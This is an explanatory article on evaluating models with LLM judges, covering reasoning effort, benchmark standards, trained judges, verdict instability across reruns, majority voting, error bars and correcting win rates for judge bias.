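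Some other judges gain nothing from the extra effort. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared two settings of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 gradings of proofs. At the high setting, the model used about 10,400 reasoning tokens per proof instead of 2,400, and the cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61. Ten decisions changed, but they cancelled out, so agreement with the reference grades was 84% at both settings. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did improve, from 72% agreement at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting.

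*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that, across nine sets of rubric-graded material, high reasoning effort changed each judge's overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point. With high effort, one judge's accuracy on long-form answers fell from 71.5% to 68.4%.

A judge with a small reasoning budget can do worse than one that doesn't reason at all. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tested judges on recordings of AI agents that operate a computer. More reasoning effort generally helped, but some models did better with no reasoning than with low effort. The paper suggests that a tight budget may cut the reasoning short, which can't happen when the model doesn't reason.

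These results don't establish a single best setting. An evaluator can test two budgets on a few hundred comparisons with known answers and use the larger one only if it improves accuracy.

### What the benchmarks count as correct

The benchmarks behind these figures use different standards for which answer is better, and JudgeBench's is the strictest. The survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes it as 350 difficult pairs from knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In each pair, one answer is objectively correct and the other is wrong, and style has no effect on the label. High accuracy on JudgeBench therefore shows that a judge can detect errors, but not that it shares people's preferences in writing.

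RewardBench includes many comparisons without a clear right answer. Cao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why the second batch of pancakes browns much faster than the first. One answer briefly explains that the pan is already hot. The other also covers leftover batter and oil and the type of pan. RewardBench labels the longer answer as better, though someone in the middle of cooking might well prefer the short one. RewardBench 2, its harder successor, also labels answers by its own criteria.

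Cao and colleagues compared 21 judges in September 2026, from a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to Kimi-K3 with 2.8 trillion. The judges' disagreements show how hard each benchmark still is. On 8% of the RewardBench pairs, 15% of the RewardBench 2 pairs and 27% of the JudgeBench pairs, at least a third of the judges that reached a verdict disagreed with the rest. Every JudgeBench pair contains one wrong answer, so at least a third of those judges chose it in more than a quarter of the pairs.

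Judges agree with people less often on open-ended answers. Cao and colleagues tested all 21 judges on 11,765 pairs from 17 sources, with about two-thirds of the pairs labeled by human preference. The best judge, Kimi-K3, matched the label 72.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human raters also disagree with each other, so no judge could come close to 100% on such data.

To study why judges disagree, Cao and colleagues also had each judge compare the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and factual accuracy. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home-workout plans was better. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 that were consistent on insight rated the first more insightful. The judges identified the same differences but weighted them differently. Across the whole collection, pairs of judges that chose opposite winners still agreed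 on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons.

That figure overstates agreement because it counts only comparisons in which both judges gave a clear verdict that stayed the same when the answers were swapped, about a fifth of the total. Agreement was also much lower on some important attributes, at 66.0% for whether the final answer is correct and 64.2% for factual accuracy. These lower rates show that judges disagree about facts, in addition to their apparent differences in priorities.

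Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons but learned from labeled examples how much weight to give each attribute for a given source. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Writing the six most important attributes into the prompt as a rubric also helped, though usually less. This suggests specifying in the judge prompt which criterion takes precedence when criteria conflict.

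Asking a second judge doesn't settle which answer people would prefer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels on all seven sets that used graded scores. Much of their agreement may come from shared errors.

### Judges trained to judge

DeepSeek trained R1 to reason by having it solve problems, but did not train it specifically to compare answers. Huang and colleagues trained models for that task by selecting 707 difficult comparisons, having R1 write the reasoning for each, and fine-tuning ordinary models on the result. They then trained the models further on human preference data, using one of two methods. One used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. The other had a second model write reasoning for the opposite verdict, so that the judge could learn from both good and bad examples. The table shows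 overall accuracy on RewardBench for two small models.

| Method | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted for a verdict only | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| Prompted to reason first | 58.8 | 77.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the 707 examples | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| Full Think-J training | 84.1 | 85.3 |
| Classifier trained on the same preferences | 83.9 | 77.3 |

A chain of thought does not in itself improve a judge's verdicts, so adding "think step by step" to an ordinary model's prompt does not make it a reasoning judge. In the second row, asking Llama-3 to reason before its verdict lowered its score by 10 points, and Qwen2.5 did not improve. Both models improved a lot once they had learned how to reason about a comparison.

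The classifier in the last row outputs only a score, and with Llama-3 it was nearly as accurate as the full method. Think-J's main advantage there was that a person could read its reasons.

Training also improved a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, from 86.5% to 90.5% on RewardBench and from 68.3% to 79.8% on RM-Bench, which tests judges on subtle errors and differences in style.

*JudgeLRM* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter judge trained with reinforcement learning matched or exceeded the much larger R1 on human-labeled comparisons. It also argues that such training helps most where judging requires reasoning, but supports this with a weak correlation of 0.20. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that small judges agreed more with the stronger judge used as the reference when trained on its high-effort rather than low-effort reasoning.

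The best fine-tuned judge in the original JudgeBench tests scored 57.43%, far below o3-mini, which had no special training as a judge. For evaluating an aligned model, a strong general reasoning model is the simpler choice. A trained judge makes sense when the evaluator has many labels of the kind the judge should reproduce, or needs a cheap model to run locally.

### How judges age

A judge trained on the answers of today's models will soon have to assess answers from better ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using competition mathematics problems. They sorted nine models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. From each model they took pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same problem. They trained three judges on each group's answers,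 using three training methods, and counted a verdict as correct only if the judge picked the right answer when the pair was shown in both orders.

All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. A strong model's wrong answers may simply be harder to recognize, so this drop alone doesn't prove that the judges were out of date. Better evidence is that when judges were tested on the same answers from the stronger models, those trained on such answers beat those trained on the weaker models' answers in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Continuing to train an old judge on new answers closed some or nearly all of this gap.

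Updating a judge did little harm to its verdicts on older models. Judges trained on strong answers scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher on weak answers than judges trained on weak answers. Unfamiliar questions were often a bigger problem than unfamiliar models. Most judges did worse on questions that had not appeared in their training than on questions that had, in one case by 10.2 points, even though the answers were new in both conditions.

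These results concern fine-tuned judges and questions with known answers, so they don't directly measure what happens to a general model such as R1. But a fixed copy of R1 has a related weakness. As the models it judges improve, more of their answers will involve problems that R1 can't solve, even though the main reason to use a reasoning judge was that it could check solutions. Keeping the judge fixed makes results comparable over time, so a laboratory that changes its judge should rerun some old comparisons with the new one.

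### Which DeepSeek, and with what settings

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has since released its V4 models. Cao and colleagues tested 21 judges, including two V4 models and three "distilled" versions of R1 (smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs), but not the full R1. V4-Pro matched the reference labels 69.8% of the time, V4-Flash 67.2%, and the best distilled model, with 32 billion parameters, 65.3%. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model from 2026, reached 71.6%. People who write "R1" sometimes mean a distilled version, which may be a considerably weaker judge than the full model.

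A recent DeepSeek model doesn't necessarily reason when used as a judge. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* used V4-Flash to give one-letter verdicts at temperature 0, with a limit of four output tokens. These settings are reasonable for a quick, cheap judge, and greedy decoding carries little risk of repetition in such a short answer. But the evidence that reasoning improves verdicts doesn't apply to a judge used this way.

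To assess a win rate, readers need the judge's exact version and not only its name, the full prompt, the reasoning budget, the sampling settings, the share of verdicts that the parser could not read, and how the evaluator counted those verdicts. A report can give all of this in two sentences: "The judge was the full DeepSeek-R1 of January 2025, with the prompt in the appendix, temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and a limit of 32,768 tokens. After one rerun, 1.2% of verdicts remained unreadable, and we counted them as ties."

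## Asking the judge more than once

For each pair of answers, the judge has some probability of choosing the aligned model's answer, and a single verdict is one random draw. Repeated runs let us estimate that probability, but they don't show whether the judge favors the better answer.

### Where the randomness comes from

With a reasoning judge, most of the randomness probably comes from sampling. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) tested R1 as a judge at temperature 0.6, the setting DeepSeek recommends. At that temperature the model sometimes writes a less probable word. A small difference early in the chain of thought can affect which answer the model checks more closely and whether it notices a mistake. A second run produces a different chain and sometimes a different verdict.

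R1 agreed with 84.9% of the RewardBench labels in that test. Asking the judge more than once helps only with mistakes that vary between runs, and an accuracy figure like this doesn't show whether the judge gets the same 15% of pairs wrong each time.

Temperature 0 should remove the randomness, but on hosted models it often doesn't. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration, had GPT-4o mini score 200 items per task ten times, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed, and the scores still varied. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, lists three likely causes from earlier work, without testing which of them applies:

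- Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order.
- Some models send each token to a few specialized subnetworks, and the choice of subnetwork can depend on the other requests in the batch.
- The provider may send the same request to different hardware on different occasions.

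These differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one is more probable. The rest of the judge's output then continues from a different text.

Running the judge locally can make its verdicts repeatable. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024), cited in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), found no variation among locally run judges at temperature 0, but a lot at higher temperatures. However, a repeatable verdict is not necessarily more reliable. If the judge always writes the same chain of thought and that chain contains a mistake, every run repeats the mistake, and the evaluator cannot tell that most other chains would not have contained it.

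### Two meanings of "flip rate"

The flip rate measures how often a judge changes its verdict on the same pair, and researchers calculate it in two ways. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, takes the most common verdict on each pair and finds the share of runs that gave a different one. Ayyagari compares every run with every other run and finds the share of comparisons in which the verdicts differ.

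Suppose a judge compares the same two answers 50 times and prefers the first answer 45 times. Yagubyan's definition gives a flip rate of 5/50, or 10%. Ayyagari's definition gives 18.4%, because 45 × 5 = 225 of the 1,225 possible pairs of runs disagree.

If the judge gives its usual verdict with probability p and the opposite verdict otherwise, a fraction of about 1 − p of the runs will differ from the majority verdict, and two runs will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). When p is close to 1, the probability that two runs disagree is nearly twice the fraction that differ from the majority.

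In Yagubyan's study, the flip rates for individual questions imply that two runs would disagree at least 18% of the time. Yagubyan reports an average flip rate of 13.6% and interprets it as one verdict in seven changing on a re-run, which understates the instability.

Yorke also compares pairs of runs, but each of her outcomes combines two verdicts, one for each order of the answers. She counts any move into or out of a tie as a change. The temperatures and the closeness of the answers also differ among the three studies, so their figures (13.6%, about 5% and 21.2%) can't be used to rank the judges.

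### Most of the flips come from close pairs

Yagubyan used two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, as judges and chose pairs of answers that would be hard to rank. For each of 29 questions, one answer came from GPT-4o mini and one from GPT-4o, and the judges' average grades for the two sets of answers were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The judges compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1.

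Few questions had a flip rate near the average of 13.6%. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on about three questions in ten, but 28% of questions had flip rates above 20%. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1 mini's most common verdict was a tie, which it gave in only 44% of runs. The order of the answers also varied at random between runs, so position may have caused some of the flips.

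At temperature 0, with ten runs per question, the average fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

Ayyagari used a more ordinary mix of comparisons. Ten models answered the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval prompts, and four judges compared each answer with the benchmark's fixed reference answer. Each judge ran ten times on identical inputs at temperature 0. Two runs of the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, disagreed on 4.9% of Arena-Hard comparisons and 5.3% of AlpacaEval comparisons. About 13% of comparisons received more than one verdict across the ten runs, and two runs disagreed on those roughly 40% of the time.

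| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval | Changes in the top of the Arena-Hard ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | None in the top five |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | Different top five in 36–56% of pairs of runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | Different top three in 51–62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | Different top five in 53% |

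The ranges in the last column depend on how the ranking breaks exact ties between models.

The judges' flip rates ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, but Ayyagari did not prevent the provider from returning stored replies to repeated requests. Stored replies would make a judge look more consistent than it is, and could explain some of the difference between judges.

Haiku almost never changed a verdict, but the top five models in its ranking changed often. The fifth and sixth models were almost tied, so a few flipped verdicts were enough to swap them. A low flip rate therefore doesn't guarantee a stable ranking when the models are very close, as an aligned model and its base can be.

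### The total holds steady while the labels change

No re-run of any judge in Ayyagari's study moved a model from beating the reference to losing to it, or the reverse. Yorke compared just two models and also found that the total was steady while individual verdicts were not. GPT-4.1 judged answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 prompts from a later version of Arena-Hard. It judged each pair in both orders, at temperature 0 and on a five-point scale. Yorke averaged the two verdicts to decide whether each prompt was a win, a tie or a loss.

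GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 against o3-mini in three runs on the same day, on a scale from 0 to 100 where 50 means the models are level. On average, 21.2% of prompts changed outcome between two runs, but the changes mostly canceled out. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved toward GPT-4.1 mini and 49 toward o3-mini.

The 21.2% is less serious than it sounds, because most of the changes were into or out of a tie. Only about 2% of prompts went from a win to a loss or the reverse. The changes were also concentrated on prompts where the judge had little preference. Of the prompts scored as an exact tie in the third run, 43.4% changed outcome between the other two runs, compared with about 5% of those with a large margin.

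Yorke suggests several reasons why her rate is so much higher than Ayyagari's. She picked two nearly equal models, so the judge's decision was close on many prompts. Combining two judge calls also gives each outcome more chances to change. Finally, her rule recorded a win when the judge declared a tie in one order and slightly preferred an answer in the other, though counting these cases as ties lowered the rate only to 19.3%.

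A judge can change a fifth of its verdicts between two runs on 500 prompts and still give a win rate that moves by only a point or two, because most of the changes cancel out. Suppose the judge gives one verdict on each of N prompts and never declares a tie, and two runs disagree on a share d of the prompts. The standard deviation of the win rate from one run to the next is then √(d / 2N). With 500 prompts, it is about 0.7 percentage points if d is 5%, and 1.4 points if d is 20%.

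A small difference in score can change a model's rank when many models have similar scores. GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th in the three runs when scored against 27 other models by Arena-Hard's own method.

The contrast matters more to anyone who uses the individual verdicts, whether to train a model or to find the prompts on which a new checkpoint got worse. One of Yorke's prompts was a programming problem with three worked examples, so she could check the answers by running them. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three examples and o3-mini's passed them all, yet the judge gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win. When she repeated the evaluation three months later, she got the opposite verdict. The provider may have updated the judge model in the meantime, but someone who used only the first run would have recorded a wrong label with no sign of the error.

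### Does reasoning make a judge less steady?

Two runs can diverge at many points in a long chain of thought, so a reasoning judge could be less repeatable than one that only outputs a letter. Yorke tested eight versions of the judge's instructions and found some support for this. With instructions to reason first, 17.7% to 21.2% of GPT-4.1's outcomes changed on a re-run, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% with instructions to give only a verdict.

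The comparison is confounded because, under Arena-Hard's criteria, the shorter instructions also left out other steps, such as writing a reference answer. They changed the verdicts too, raising the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5% and lowering the average score by about four points.

A judge's verdicts can become more stable without becoming more accurate. The small Qwen3 judges in the RewardBench tests described earlier were more accurate when they reasoned, so switching off a judge's reasoning to lower its flip rate might leave it making the same mistakes more consistently.

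Ayyagari's figures don't settle the matter, because the main judge ran with a reasoning budget of 128 tokens, the smallest that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts. Ayyagari points out that a normal budget could make the judge steadier, by letting it finish its checks, or less steady, by giving it more ways to reach a conclusion.

### Votes, averages and probabilities

An evaluator can combine several verdicts on the same pair by taking the most common one (majority vote) or the mean. If the judge picks the aligned model in 7 runs out of 10, the model gets a full win under majority vote and 0.7 of a win under the mean. Yagubyan recommends majority voting and Ayyagari averages the runs, but neither compares the two methods.

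Averaging the judge's repeated verdicts and taking a majority vote on each prompt can give very different win rates, even with the same judge and answers. Suppose that on each of 100 prompts the judge picks the aligned model's answer 60% of the time. A single run gives a win rate of about 60%, and so does the mean of 11 runs, with less noise. A majority vote over 11 runs raises the expected win rate to 75%, and with enough votes it approaches 100%.

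The mean estimates how often the judge picks the aligned model, while the majority vote estimates the number of prompts on which the judge leans toward it, even slightly. Both are legitimate, but a win rate based on majority votes isn't comparable with one based on single verdicts, and a paper that uses voting should state the number of votes. For an overall win rate, the mean is safer because adding repeats doesn't change the expected result. Majority voting suits cases where each prompt needs a single label.

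The evaluation also needs a rule for votes that produce no majority. If the judge can declare a tie, the most common of the three possible verdicts may have less than half the votes, and six votes can split three to three.

When the judge outputs a single letter, one run can replace repeated sampling. Many models can report the probability they assigned to each possible next token, so the evaluator can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly. A 70% probability for "A" gives roughly the same information as dozens of sampled verdicts. AlpacaEval uses this method.

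The method is much less useful for a reasoning judge. By the time R1 writes its verdict, its chain of thought has usually determined the winner, so the probability of the stated winner is likely to be close to 100%. That probability measures how strongly this one chain supports the verdict, not how often other chains would lead to the opposite one. Estimating that requires several complete runs.

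### What a vote can and cannot correct

Majority voting makes a judge more accurate on pairs where it is right more often than wrong. If each verdict is right with probability p, independently of the others, then a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which covers three right verdicts and the three ways of getting exactly two. Larger votes work the same way:

| Chance that one verdict is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
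|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

In the last row, voting makes the judge less accurate. If some feature of a wrong answer misleads the judge in 60% of runs, a single verdict is right 40% of the time, and a majority vote over 11 runs is right 25% of the time. Voting favors the verdict the judge reaches most often, whether or not it is correct.

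On a real benchmark, the probability that the judge is right differs from pair to pair. Suppose it is 90% on 80 pairs and 20% on another 20. A single run gets 76 pairs right on average, a majority of three gets about 79.8, and a majority of 11 gets about 80.2, so three votes give nearly all of the gain. Further votes don't help, because the majority is wrong almost every time on the 20 pairs that the judge usually gets wrong.

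DeepSeek measured the effect of voting on labeled comparisons. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model that DeepSeek released shortly before R1, averaged 87.0 on RewardBench with one verdict per pair and 89.6 with six votes. The improvement varied by category:

| RewardBench category | One verdict | Six votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 79.8 | 82.6 |
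| Safety | 87.0 | 89.5 |
| Reasoning | 84.3 | 89.2 |

The Reasoning category gained most, as one would expect if the judge often made mistakes there that it avoided in other runs. Voting doesn't always help this much. In the earlier tests, it added less than a point for the small Qwen3 judge.

R1 may make errors that voting can't fix. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, R1 scored 95.6 on the Reasoning category but 73.3 on Safety, well below DeepSeek-V3's 87.0, although the two models may have been tested with different prompts. If R1 follows a different refusal policy from the one behind the Safety labels, it will probably do so in most runs, and the majority verdict will then disagree with the labels too.

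The flip rate doesn't measure whether the judge is correct. A pair whose verdicts split 70 to 30 has the same flip rate whether the majority verdict is right or wrong, and a judge that is wrong every time has a flip rate of zero. Distinguishing these cases requires labeled examples.

Changing the judge or the prompt can show that a verdict that stays the same across repeated runs still depends on the setup. Ayyagari tested judges on 15 pairs of models in which one seemed likely to beat the other, for example because its developer sells it as the more capable version. Gemini produced the expected order in all ten runs for 12 pairs, but at least one Claude judge did not do so for four of those 12. When Yagubyan reworded the judge's prompt without changing its meaning and reran ten questions 20 times with each judge, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Dalerci and colleagues, whose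 judges scored single answers, found that scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs of the same judge. These comparisons don't show which verdict was correct, but after a few repeats, a second judge or a reworded prompt is likely to be more informative than another run of the same setup.

### How many repeats to use

For an overall win rate, one verdict in each order of the two responses is usually enough if the evaluation has several hundred prompts and the gap between the models is large, because random variation in the judge's verdicts mostly cancels out. Extra judge calls are often more useful on new prompts, which reduce a larger source of error.

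Even so, the evaluator should rerun the complete evaluation at least once, because a single run doesn't show how much the result varies. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for a published ranking. Averaging R runs divides the judge's contribution to the standard deviation by √R, so five runs reduce it from 1.4 points to about 0.6. The extra runs are worthwhile when the claimed improvement is only a point or two.

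Labels for single prompts need many more trials. Yagubyan simulated smaller votes by drawing from the 50 trials and checked how often they matched the majority of all 50. One trial matched 86.6% of the time, three matched about 90%, and 11 were needed for 95%. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own usual verdict, not how often the label was right. Since the small votes came from the same trials as the majority they were compared with, new trials would probably match somewhat less often.

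Eleven is also an average over two different groups of questions. For the 14 questions with flip rates below 10%, three trials were enough to reach 95%. For the other 15 questions, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and even 50 trials were too few to reach 95%.

It therefore makes sense to vary the number of trials by prompt. Yagubyan suggests screening every prompt with 5 to 10 trials, then running 20 to 50 on the ambiguous ones. Screening will miss some of these, since a judge that favors one answer 70% of the time still gives five identical verdicts 17% of the time. If a prompt remains nearly even after 20 trials, calling it a tie is more honest than running the judge until one answer gets ahead. Half the trials should show the answers in the opposite order, or the vote may reflect the judge's preference for one position.

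None of this advice on numbers comes from tests of R1. Yagubyan's judges were small models without long reasoning, Yorke's main judge was GPT-4.1, and Ayyagari's ran at temperature 0 with almost no reasoning budget. R1 runs at temperature 0.6 and writes thousands of tokens before each verdict, so it could be steadier or less steady than any of them.

A pilot can supply the missing flip rate for R1. Ayyagari suggests 50 prompts with 10 runs each to test how Gemini's reasoning budget affects its stability, and the same 500 calls would give a rough figure for R1. The pilot should use the settings planned for the real evaluation and keep the order of the answers fixed, so that position effects don't count as random flips. Whoever runs it should also check that the provider isn't returning stored replies. If two runs disagree on 20% of the pairs, a 500-prompt evaluation needs four full runs to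 be as steady as a single run of a judge whose runs disagree on 5%.

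## Error bars and correction for judge mistakes

Rerunning the judge on the same prompts and answers shows how much the win rate varies between runs. An error bar should also cover the variation from using other prompts, or other answers from the same two models. It would still cover only random variation, so if the judge makes more mistakes in one model's favor than in the other's, the win rate needs a separate correction, which requires human labels.

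### Three sources of chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The standard error measures how far the average score on the sample is likely to fall from the population average. Miller splits the underlying variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers, but scoring with a judge adds a third part.

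Score each verdict as 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The law of total variance says that the variance of a score equals the variance between group averages plus the average variance within groups. Applying it first to prompts, and then to the answers within each prompt, gives three terms that add up to the variance of a single verdict:

- V_prompt is how much the aligned model's chance of winning varies from one prompt to another.
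- V_answer is how much that chance varies on one prompt, depending on which answers the two models happen to produce.
- V_judge is how much the verdict varies when the judge sees the same two answers again.

Averaging several independent draws divides their variance by the number of draws. With N prompts, K pairs of answers per prompt and R verdicts per pair, the result is

standard error = √[(V_prompt + V_answer/K + V_judge/(K × R)) / N]

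Adding prompts shrinks all three terms, and adding answers per prompt shrinks the last two. Adding verdicts on the same answers shrinks only the last one.

The table gives the half-width of the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors) for an evaluation with 500 prompts, a true win rate near 50% and no ties. Under these conditions, the variance of a single verdict is 0.25. We assume that 0.05 of this is judge noise, which means that two runs of the judge disagree on 10% of prompts. For the third row, we also assume that the remaining 0.20 splits evenly between prompts and answers.

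| Design | Judge calls | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts, one verdict each | 500 | 4.4 points |
| 500 prompts, five verdicts on the same pair of answers | 2,500 | 4.0 points |
| 500 prompts, five fresh pairs of answers, one verdict each | 2,500 | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 prompts, one verdict each | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 2,500 prompts, one verdict each | 2,500 | 2.0 points |

Five verdicts per pair cost five times as much as one and narrow the interval by less than half a point. Even unlimited verdicts would only narrow it to 3.9 points. Nearly any other use of 2,500 judge calls would be better.

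New prompts are not always available, so it matters how large the answer term is. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that randomness in the answers typically contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the questions was usually less than half that from the answers. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, comparing models question by question and averaging over several answers cut the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. These benchmarks check whether an answer is correct, so the balance could differ for a judge's preferences.

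Ayyagari found that prompt sampling is the main source of noise in leaderboard rankings. With Gemini 2.5 Pro judging ten models on Arena-Hard, six of the nine neighboring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate when only the prompts varied, three when only the judge's runs varied, and six when both did. Across seven combinations of judge and benchmark, adding judge noise to prompt sampling made at most one more pair too close to separate. But Ayyagari generated each model's answers once and kept them fixed. With a single answer per prompt, a lucky answer can't be distinguished from a favorable prompt, so the noise attributed to prompts includes random variation in the answers. The result is therefore compatible with the previous finding, though it appears to contradict it, and both suggest that most of the budget should not go toward reducing judge noise.

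Generating answers at temperature 0 removes the noise from sampling but can increase the variance between questions by the same amount. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is 1/12, and sampling one answer per question adds 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets half the questions right and half wrong, and the variance between questions alone is 1/4. Averaging more answers per question can no longer reduce the total. Temperature 0 can also change the average score, and Miller advises against using it just to reduce noise.

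Ties narrow the interval. Over 500 prompts, a 66% win rate has a half-width of 2.0 points if it consists of 32% wins and 68% ties, but 4.2 points if there are no ties. The usual standard error formula for win-or-lose data, √[w(1 − w)/N], leads to a half-width of 4.2 points in both cases, which is too wide when there are many ties. Computing the standard deviation of the actual scores avoids this error.

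### Why 2,500 verdicts are not 2,500 data points

Repeated verdicts on the same prompt are correlated, so the formula for independent data makes the interval too narrow. With five verdicts on each of 500 prompts, treating all 2,500 as independent gives a half-width of 2.0 points instead of the correct 4.0. If a judge always gives the same verdict on a given prompt, the four repeats add no information, but pooling them would still shrink the interval by more than half.

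The simplest remedy is to average the verdicts on each prompt, which leaves 500 scores, and then divide the standard deviation of those scores by √500. This also handles verdicts from both answer orders and several sampled answers. It doesn't require separate estimates of the three variance terms, because the spread of the per-prompt averages already reflects all of them.

Prompts can be related too, such as the same question in ten languages or several questions about one document. A model that does well on one will tend to do well on the others. A clustered standard error accounts for this. To compute it, we subtract the overall win rate from every score and add up the differences within each group of related prompts. We then square each group's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of scores. If the scores within a group are unrelated, the result is about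 the same as the ordinary standard error. If they are identical, each group counts as one observation. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, three times the ordinary 0.44.

A bootstrap estimates the same interval by simulation. The evaluator draws 500 prompts at random from the original 500, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn prompt keeps all its verdicts. The evaluator then recomputes the win rate, repeats the draw and the calculation several thousand times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, but it is convenient for more complicated estimates, such as a Bradley–Terry ranking or the corrected win rates below.

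When the judge has run several times on each prompt, the bootstrap can either sample one run or average them all. Ayyagari's bootstrap samples one of the ten runs at random for each prompt it draws, because the aim was to describe a leaderboard that runs its judge once. If a paper reports the average of five runs, its bootstrap should average them too, or the interval will be slightly too wide.

None of these intervals accounts for variation due to the wording of the judge's instructions, because that wording stays the same throughout. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) separates the effects of wording, answer order and repeated calls, and warns that simple estimates from a few calls mix these effects together. In that paper, lowering the temperature of a Qwen judge made its repeated calls more consistent, but its sensitivity to wording rose nearly fivefold when properly estimated,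 a rise that the simple estimate did not show.

### Planning the number of prompts

An interval of ±4.4 points might suggest that 500 prompts are enough to detect a true win rate of 55%. Often they aren't, because the observed rate will land below 54.4% by chance in a large share of evaluations. A standard plan accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference that doesn't exist, and asks for an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Miller's sample-size formula then becomes, for a win rate that differs from 50% by δ,

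N = 7.85 × (V_prompt + V_answer/K + V_judge/(K × R)) / δ²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance, before rounding. With one verdict per prompt and a variance of 0.25, the requirements are as follows:

| True win rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 53% | about 2,200 |
| 55% | about 790 |
| 60% | about 200 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many prompts. With 500 prompts, Arena-Hard can reliably detect a true win rate of about 56% or higher, and with 805, AlpacaEval can detect about 55% or higher. Neither benchmark is likely to show a two-point gain from a new training method.

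When two aligned models were both compared against the same base model, Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt and computing the standard error of those differences. Checking whether the two models' intervals overlap ignores the fact that they probably did well on many of the same prompts. If each model's scores have a variance of 0.25 and the correlation between them is 0.5, the half-width for the difference over 500 prompts is 4.4 points, compared with 6.2 if the two win rates are treated as unrelated.

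### Mistakes that don't average out

More prompts make a win rate more precise, but they bring it closer to the judge's average verdict, which may differ from the average human verdict. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. A test that misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones gives the wrong figure for how common a disease is, but anyone who knows both error rates can calculate the true figure.

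For a judge without ties, let s be the probability that it recognizes a true win for the aligned model, and t the probability that it recognizes a true loss. Statisticians call these sensitivity and specificity. The judge reports a win in two cases, when it recognizes a true win and when it mistakes a true loss for one:

observed rate = s × true rate + (1 − t) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

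corrected rate = (observed rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Suppose the judge correctly identifies 85% of true wins (s = 0.85) and 75% of true losses (t = 0.75), so it mistakes losses for wins more often than the reverse. A model that is no better than its base would then show a win rate of 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 55%. With enough prompts, that false gain would be statistically significant. After correction, an observed win rate of 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.25)/(0.85 + 0.75 − 1) = 58.3%.

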